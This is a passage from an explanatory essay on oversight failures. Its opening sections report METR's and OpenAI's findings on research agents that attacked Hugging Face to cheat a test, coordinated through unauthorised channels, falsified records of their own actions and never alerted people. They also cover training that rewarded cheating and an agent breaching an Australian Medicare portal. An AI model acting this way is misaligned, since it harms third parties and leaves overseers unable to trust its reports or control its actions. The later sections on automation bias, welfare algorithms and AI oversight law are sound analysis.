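METR had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and solutions or records for roughly 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two readings overlap, since the record of another run might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had evaluated it. But an agent that already had its flag had little reason to make stealing solutions its main aim, so METR's reading fits the later stages better.

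The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting it on the first day. By OpenAI's account, the operation brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Unlike the boat in the racing game, which earned points by circling, these agents were pursuing a score that they had wrongly inferred from a published paper.

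The agents understood what they were allowed to do. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task, and METR found no case in which an agent decided that it was. One wrote, "task [is] impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. Another agent, which had found the passwords that the attack relied on, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set because it considered this manipulative. No agent tried to alert a person, and METR found at most six that considered it.

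The agents did not act as though they wanted to survive, either. Some agreed to experiments that would probably crash their own runs, because the results might help others cheat. Many of these volunteers were giving up little, since they believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the flag too early, but an agent that put its own continuation first would not have volunteered.

METR's investigation had serious limits. It covered only one week and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Because the records were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Commenters on the LessWrong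 version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that an inquiry with these restrictions should not be called independent. The broad outline of the findings is still fairly secure, because OpenAI's own account agrees with it and is unflattering to the company, but the counts of motives are much less reliable.

### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour partly to how the research model was trained. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received full reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of parts of the system it was not meant to touch, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI found that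 this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

Impossible tasks are particularly good at teaching an agent to cheat. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and training strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt in proportion to

(reward for this attempt) − (average reward for all attempts).

When a task is impossible, cheating is the only behaviour that training can reward. Suppose an agent attempts such a task 1,000 times, and one attempt earns a reward of 1 by cheating while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.001. If training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, it strengthens the cheating attempt with a weight of 0.999 and slightly weakens the 999 honest ones. If the task were possible and half of the attempts succeeded honestly, the same cheating attempt would have a weight of only about 0.5,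 and training would strengthen about 500 honest attempts just as much.

OpenAI says it sometimes set impossible tasks in training by accident, because of faults in its systems. In May 2026, for instance, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet that it could not reach. This is the same kind of mistake as predicting cost in place of need. In both cases, the system learned from a measure that gave the highest marks to something other than what the designers wanted.

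The unauthorised communication has a different origin, closer to that of the CoinRun failure. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool when a task allowed it, and it believes the models then began to cooperate by other means when the tool was unavailable. OpenAI had rewarded cooperation correctly in the original tasks, but the behaviour spread to situations where OpenAI did not want it. Training later reinforced some of this unwanted behaviour, so both mechanisms contributed.

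OpenAI based these explanations on records of past training. They are plausible and fit what Anthropic found in its controlled study, but OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears. Zech and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for pneumonia when they varied its prevalence between hospitals.

### Planning, cooperation and knowledge of the test

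Designers have always trained systems on imperfect measures, and they still do with general-purpose agents, but these agents exploit the gap between the measure and the intended goal in a different way. The health software made the same error for every patient, and one correction to its target removed most of it. The boat found its lagoon by trying actions mostly at random over many games. The agents in July worked out new ways to cheat during the test, and when one approach failed they tried another. Persistence made the cheating worse, as OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when allowed to reason for longer.

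Together, the agents could do more than any one of them could alone. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned jobs to many others. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when only other agents could use the reports. But they overwrote one another's work, acted on false theories and never found a general way to deceive the scorer. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them.

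The agents also knew they were being tested and reasoned about how the test would judge them. At least 20% of those METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but an agent that can falsify its records for a scorer might also mislead a human investigator. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that recognises tests might also behave well only while it is being tested, a milder version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The July agents instead behaved worse in a test than OpenAI's models seem to in ordinary use.

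OpenAI calls the incident an outlier mainly because it arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. The company later built a test of how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. But this reduction leaves the tendency in the model and depends on every setting having the same protection, which OpenAI's internal tests lacked.

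The behaviour was not unusual, though its scale may have been. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported cases in which its agents escaped from their test environments to cheat. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That forecast goes well beyond the evidence in the report, but the number of similar incidents is evidence that this one was not a freak accident.

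OpenAI has since been trying to change what it rewards by adding scoring that considers how an agent completed a task and gives credit for recognising an impossible task and stopping. This is equivalent to replacing cost with illness in the health software, but it is harder because the person or model judging the agent's methods has to recognise cheating that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after the incident and restarted a large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements.

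OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The comparison comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the model may have recognised them as tests.

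## Human supervisors who miss errors or act too late

OpenAI's staff noticed the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it began. Like most organisations that run automated systems, the company was relying on people to catch its software's errors. Decades ago, psychologists used evidence from factories and aircraft to explain why people find this hard.

### Rare, hard cases and no practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. They have to deal with the rare, hard cases but no longer do the routine work that used to keep their skills up.

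An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running did, because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

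Lack of time makes this worse. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information, much as Waymo's remote assistant did when responding to a car's query about a school bus.

Human supervisors also lose attention. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

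Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot repeat the computer's work in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is about right where the effects of a bad decision stay hidden until it is too late to change them, but it is too strong for some jobs. A person who could never plan delivery routes as well as a computer can still see that a parcel has gone to the wrong town.

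Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only an automatic response would work. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

### The crash in Tempe

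In 2018, Uber was relying on a person to deal with failures that developed within seconds. On the evening of 18 March, one of its test cars, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's records and cameras.

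| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle; never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
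| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead; too late to steer around her; begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected the woman early enough but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered such people and trained for them.

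Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle any real emergency during that second, but the software didn't signal to her that it had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian, which was too late for anyone to act on it.

An attentive driver would not have needed the warning. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to stop. The operator was looking down because, according to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television show for the entire trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she was using the car's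 tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully once it seems to work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not explain this case, because the show was already playing when the drive began. Watching it was a deliberate breach of the rules, but the operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times, so from experience, she would have had reason to think looking away was safe. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it seldom checked.

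Uber had also removed safeguards that might have compensated for a distracted operator. Each car carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the braking might have avoided her less often in reality.

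When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. The braking can help even when no one has time to react, and Bainbridge had recommended this kind of automatic response for fast failures.

### Drivers supervising Autopilot

Uber's operators were paid employees with at least three weeks of training. Tesla has given a similar job to ordinary drivers. Its Autopilot system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over.

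NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Yet in 82% of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or did not brake at all.

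These drivers had passed the check that Tesla then used to confirm they were engaged, so the check was a poor proxy for attention, as cost had been for medical need. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for switching off its automatic steering when a driver turned the wheel to correct the car's course, whereas other makers' systems paused and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

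These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time. They cannot show how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, or whether those users crash more than other drivers. NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. But many of the drivers in these crashes had several seconds in which to act and did not use them.

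In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add stronger controls against misuse. Four months later, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The agency cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in vehicles that already had the fix. Part of the fix took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 vehicles, about 99% of those recalled, had received the fix, but this figure does not measure whether drivers now watch the road.

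NHTSA has since opened other investigations into Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. By December 2025, one investigation covered 62 complaints about cars that had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many of the drivers in accidents said that the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla responds that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Those instructions may matter in court, but they do little to help drivers stay attentive.

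In March 2026 the agency escalated another investigation, into crashes in fog, glare and other conditions in which the cameras see poorly. According to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software had not quickly alerted the driver to take over. Tesla said that newer software would have prevented three of them. NHTSA (2026) said that engineers would study how well an updated system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. Bainbridge's question about who would notice when an alarm stops working applies here, because the system uses the same cameras to detect hazards and to detect poor visibility. A driver who waits for the alert may therefore never get one.

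Public records are of little help in judging whether supervision has improved. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in partly redacted federal records. Even if a system was switched on during a crash, it may not have caused the crash, and an attentive driver may not have been able to prevent it.

### Wrong advice to people who are paying attention

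Automation bias can also mislead people who can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

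| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped radiologists a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but made almost no difference when they were right. Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with accurate suggestions would not find out which staff members could catch an error. The experiment was harsher than normal work in one respect, since few hospitals would use a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But a more accurate product might make people less suspicious, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

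Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to spot or more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the advice on three of the six cases for one group, but not for the other.

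The doctors who received faulty advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The advice was wrong in only half of their cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small and used written cases, and doctors with a real patient could order more tests. But the doctors were trained and free to ignore the advice, so training alone does not seem to be enough to prevent such mistakes.

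*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI assistance usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

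People who knew about birds could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while people reading hotel reviews could not. These results quantify Bainbridge's objection. Supervision adds accuracy when the supervisor knows something the system does not, but a supervisor who is simply worse at the task will often overrule the system wrongly. Combinations of humans and AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

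A supervisor who makes a system slightly less accurate on average might still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, but most of these experiments could not measure whether supervisors do this. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved systems as capable as today's.

### More decisions and weaker checks

If a system becomes more accurate, one might expect fewer errors to get past its supervisors. But the number that gets through is

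number of decisions × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss,

and a better system can increase the first and last of these.

Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the 100 errors, so 60 get through. The insurer then buys a better system that gets only 0.5% wrong, and uses it for 100,000 claims a month. If the reviewers catch only 20% of the 500 errors, 400 get through, nearly seven times as many as before.

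The reviewers will probably do worse. If the insurer does not hire more of them, they have a tenth of the time for each claim. Errors have also become rarer, and research that the NTSB cites shows that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. The old reviewers found one error in every 250 claims they reviewed, and the new ones find one in every 1,000, which would tempt almost anybody to stop looking closely. To keep missed errors at 60, they would have to catch 88% of the errors.

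The new system may still be an improvement, because the share of claims with an uncorrected error has fallen from 0.6% to 0.4%. If people previously decided the other 90,000 claims and made more mistakes, customers are better off. The total number of uncorrected errors matters most where the software makes decisions that no one made before, or where each error does serious harm.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

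Something like this has been happening in software development. Before programmers add a change to a shared program, a colleague normally reviews it. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineers' work, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that developers on teams with heavy AI use completed 98% more changes, while review time rose by 91%. These teams may have differed in other ways. A longer review is also not necessarily more careful, since a change may spend much of that time waiting for a reviewer.

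Code reviewers have some advantages over the operator in Tempe. They can usually take their time, and they can run and test the program, which gives them evidence independent of the AI's explanation. But in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study used an early assistant, and current models probably write much safer code. Users' misplaced confidence may be slower to improve, because it depends on the user as well as the model.

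Training can make the reviewer's job harder. Developers often train language models on people's approval of their answers, which is only a proxy for whether the answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in a reading task and 18 points in a programming task. Some of the programs had become harder to read, and some were wrong but passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote.

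The researchers had not asked for deceptive programs, but training rewarded any program that got past the reviewers, much as OpenAI's training rewarded agents for cheating on impossible tasks. The operators Bainbridge described did not have this problem, because chemical plants are not trained to look as though they are working properly. The models in the study were small and the reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional code review.

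### AI that helps people judge AI

If people cannot check a system's work unaided, another AI system might help them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code that ChatGPT had written. To test it, they had people insert subtle bugs into the code and record them. The critic found many more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did.

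The critic also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught more bugs than those who worked alone, and made fewer false reports than the critic did by itself. The person was still useful because checking an alleged bug in a particular line is often easier than finding one in the whole program. The method improves the chance of noticing an error, but it helps less with errors that can't be seen in any single line. A person who trusts the critic too much may also stop looking for problems it has not reported.

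In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the answers.

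Much of this gain probably came from learning what was in the story. In an earlier experiment, judges had a limited time to read part of the text themselves, and debate did not help them answer the questions (Parrish et al., 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). The experiments differ in other ways too, since the earlier one used short exchanges and arguments written by people. Still, they suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have evidence that the judge cannot get in any other way.

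In real disputes, judges also bring prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people assess claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or a single one. Debate led to more accurate judgements overall, but people who began with mainstream views gained more than sceptics did. The overall gain is encouraging because people hold strong opinions about COVID-19. However, the researchers could score the judgements only because the truth of each claim was already fairly well established.

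In Khan and colleagues' debates, software marked which quotations came from the story, so the judge would notice if a debater invented evidence. Supervisors of AI agents often have no such tool. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records of the July attack. They could check individual passages, but no one had time to read everything the model might have left out.

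## Organisations that fail to correct the systems they run

A reviewer who spots an error still needs an organisation that will act on it. Narrow systems cannot resist correction by themselves, so when one repeats the same mistake for years, the reason usually lies with the organisation that runs it. The organisation may keep its reasoning secret, already be counting on the system's savings, make decisions faster than people can appeal them, or expect the people it harms to prove the system wrong. Official inquiries into three welfare systems have described all four problems in detail.

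### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The program compared claimants' statements with employers' records and flagged discrepancies. According to the claimants' account, as set out by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer had reason to check. The claimants said that if no answer came within ten days, the program could make a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case.

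The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A person accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages or tax refunds. Claimants had to disprove the accusation, and those who had never seen it lost by default.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the program's first two years. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that MiDAS decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, so the agency wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people even with a person involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures do not show that staff halved the error rate.

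The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Robodebt and the savings in the budget

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly gave annual totals. The scheme filled the gap with an average:

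assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26.

Suppose a woman claimed benefits while out of work for 13 fortnights, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average made it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits seldom have them. She would have had to find payslips that could be several years old to clear herself.

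The 2015–16 federal budget had already included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from the wider crackdown that the scheme was part of. If officials had admitted that the method was wrong, they would have created a budget shortfall, whereas each false debt that somebody paid counted towards the savings target.

The scheme also grew faster than the means of correcting it. An Australian Senate committee reported in 2017 that the number of letters had risen from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. If 5% of recipients appealed and a tribunal could hear 500 appeals a week, the backlog would grow by 500 cases a week and reach 26,000 after a year.

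Some of those who did appeal won, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that their wins changed nothing for anyone else. The tribunal did not publish its decisions on these appeals, and the department did not challenge them in court, where a ruling against it would have been public and binding. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging method did not fit the law, and that the proposal to cabinet had left this out.

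The government stopped relying on averages in November 2019, after a recipient named Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to give applications for childcare allowance a risk score, and staff reviewed those that scored highest. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that until October 2018 the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. It found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who reviewed applications received no explanation of the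 scores. They therefore could not tell whether a high score was justified.

The greatest harm came from the penalties. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs could lose the allowance for the whole year. Someone who received €9,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority, because the highest administrative court had upheld this reading until 2019. Some parents who asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

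The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims. The model did not select all of them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the allowances of 232 families who had used the same childcare agency, which human investigators had selected.

### What the welfare cases are evidence for

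| System | Method | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mostly fixed rules | Made fraud findings, often with no one reviewing them |
| Robodebt | Fixed arithmetic | Calculated the alleged debt |
| Dutch risk model | Machine learning | Chose which applications staff would review |

Only the Dutch system learned from examples, so the other two provide no evidence about shortcuts, distribution shift or any other weakness of learned models. Robodebt is wrongly cited as a failure of AI, since it used a formula that was equally wrong throughout its use, for reasons any accountant could have explained.

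All three cases are still evidence about institutions. If a department can defend a one-line formula for years against its own lawyers, it could presumably defend a neural network for longer, since the fault would be harder for critics to demonstrate. Like the Boeing 737 MAX, these cases are precursors in which the shared cause is human. But they cannot show how often such failures occur, because they are well documented as a result of becoming scandals. An agency that fixed its software within a month would not have faced a royal commission.

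### What Cruise told its regulators

Companies that need a licence to operate have a stronger reason to correct their systems, provided that the regulator knows about the failures. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

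Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had mistaken the impact for a collision on the car's side and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were in view of a camera. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the road. Like Waymo's cars with the school buses, the taxi followed a good rule in a situation where following it was dangerous.

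According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video in the meetings and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

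The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

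The Cruise case was corrected much faster than Robodebt, which continued for about five years after the lawyers' first warning. Cruise also had incentives to say little, but an outside body could take its cars off the road, and a video showed what the cars had done.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to secure correction in advance. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for deciding on public benefits. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

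- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to give the system's overseers training, authority and support.

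These provisions cover time in less detail than the other three requirements for oversight. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it after entering into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

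Even then, they might not cover a European version of Robodebt. The Act's introductory text says that its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 14 would cover the Dutch model, but probably not a formula like Robodebt's that simply divides by 26.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and cites evidence such as the experiments on automation bias. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer to defend a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise justify, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of whoever chose to buy the system.

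Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that software is suitable for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Under such a rule, Michigan would have had to test, before sending any accusations, whether its staff could detect false ones.

A defender of oversight laws could answer that a reviewer who misses many errors is still better than none, and that an appeal achieves little unless somebody has the power to reverse the decision. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough access to the facts, self-control and suitable intentions. An organisation can arrange most of these. Article 14 also requires effective oversight, so a regulator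 could demand test results, such as how often reviewers catch planted errors.

This reply answers the claim that oversight is futile, but it concedes much of Green's case, because it also depends on evidence that the reviewers can do the job. In Michigan, 44% of the findings were wrong even with some staff involvement, which an agency could have described as human oversight. Article 14 could legitimise such systems or stop them, depending on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively", and they will have no cases to decide before December 2027.

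### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Article 14 would probably not have covered the agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026, even in Europe, because the Act largely exempts testing before release. Emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament show how long news of the breach took to reach people who could respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events.

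OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

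| Date (Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
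| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search the records of billions of past runs. It then waited about four weeks before emailing a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator were not told until nine days after the email arrived.

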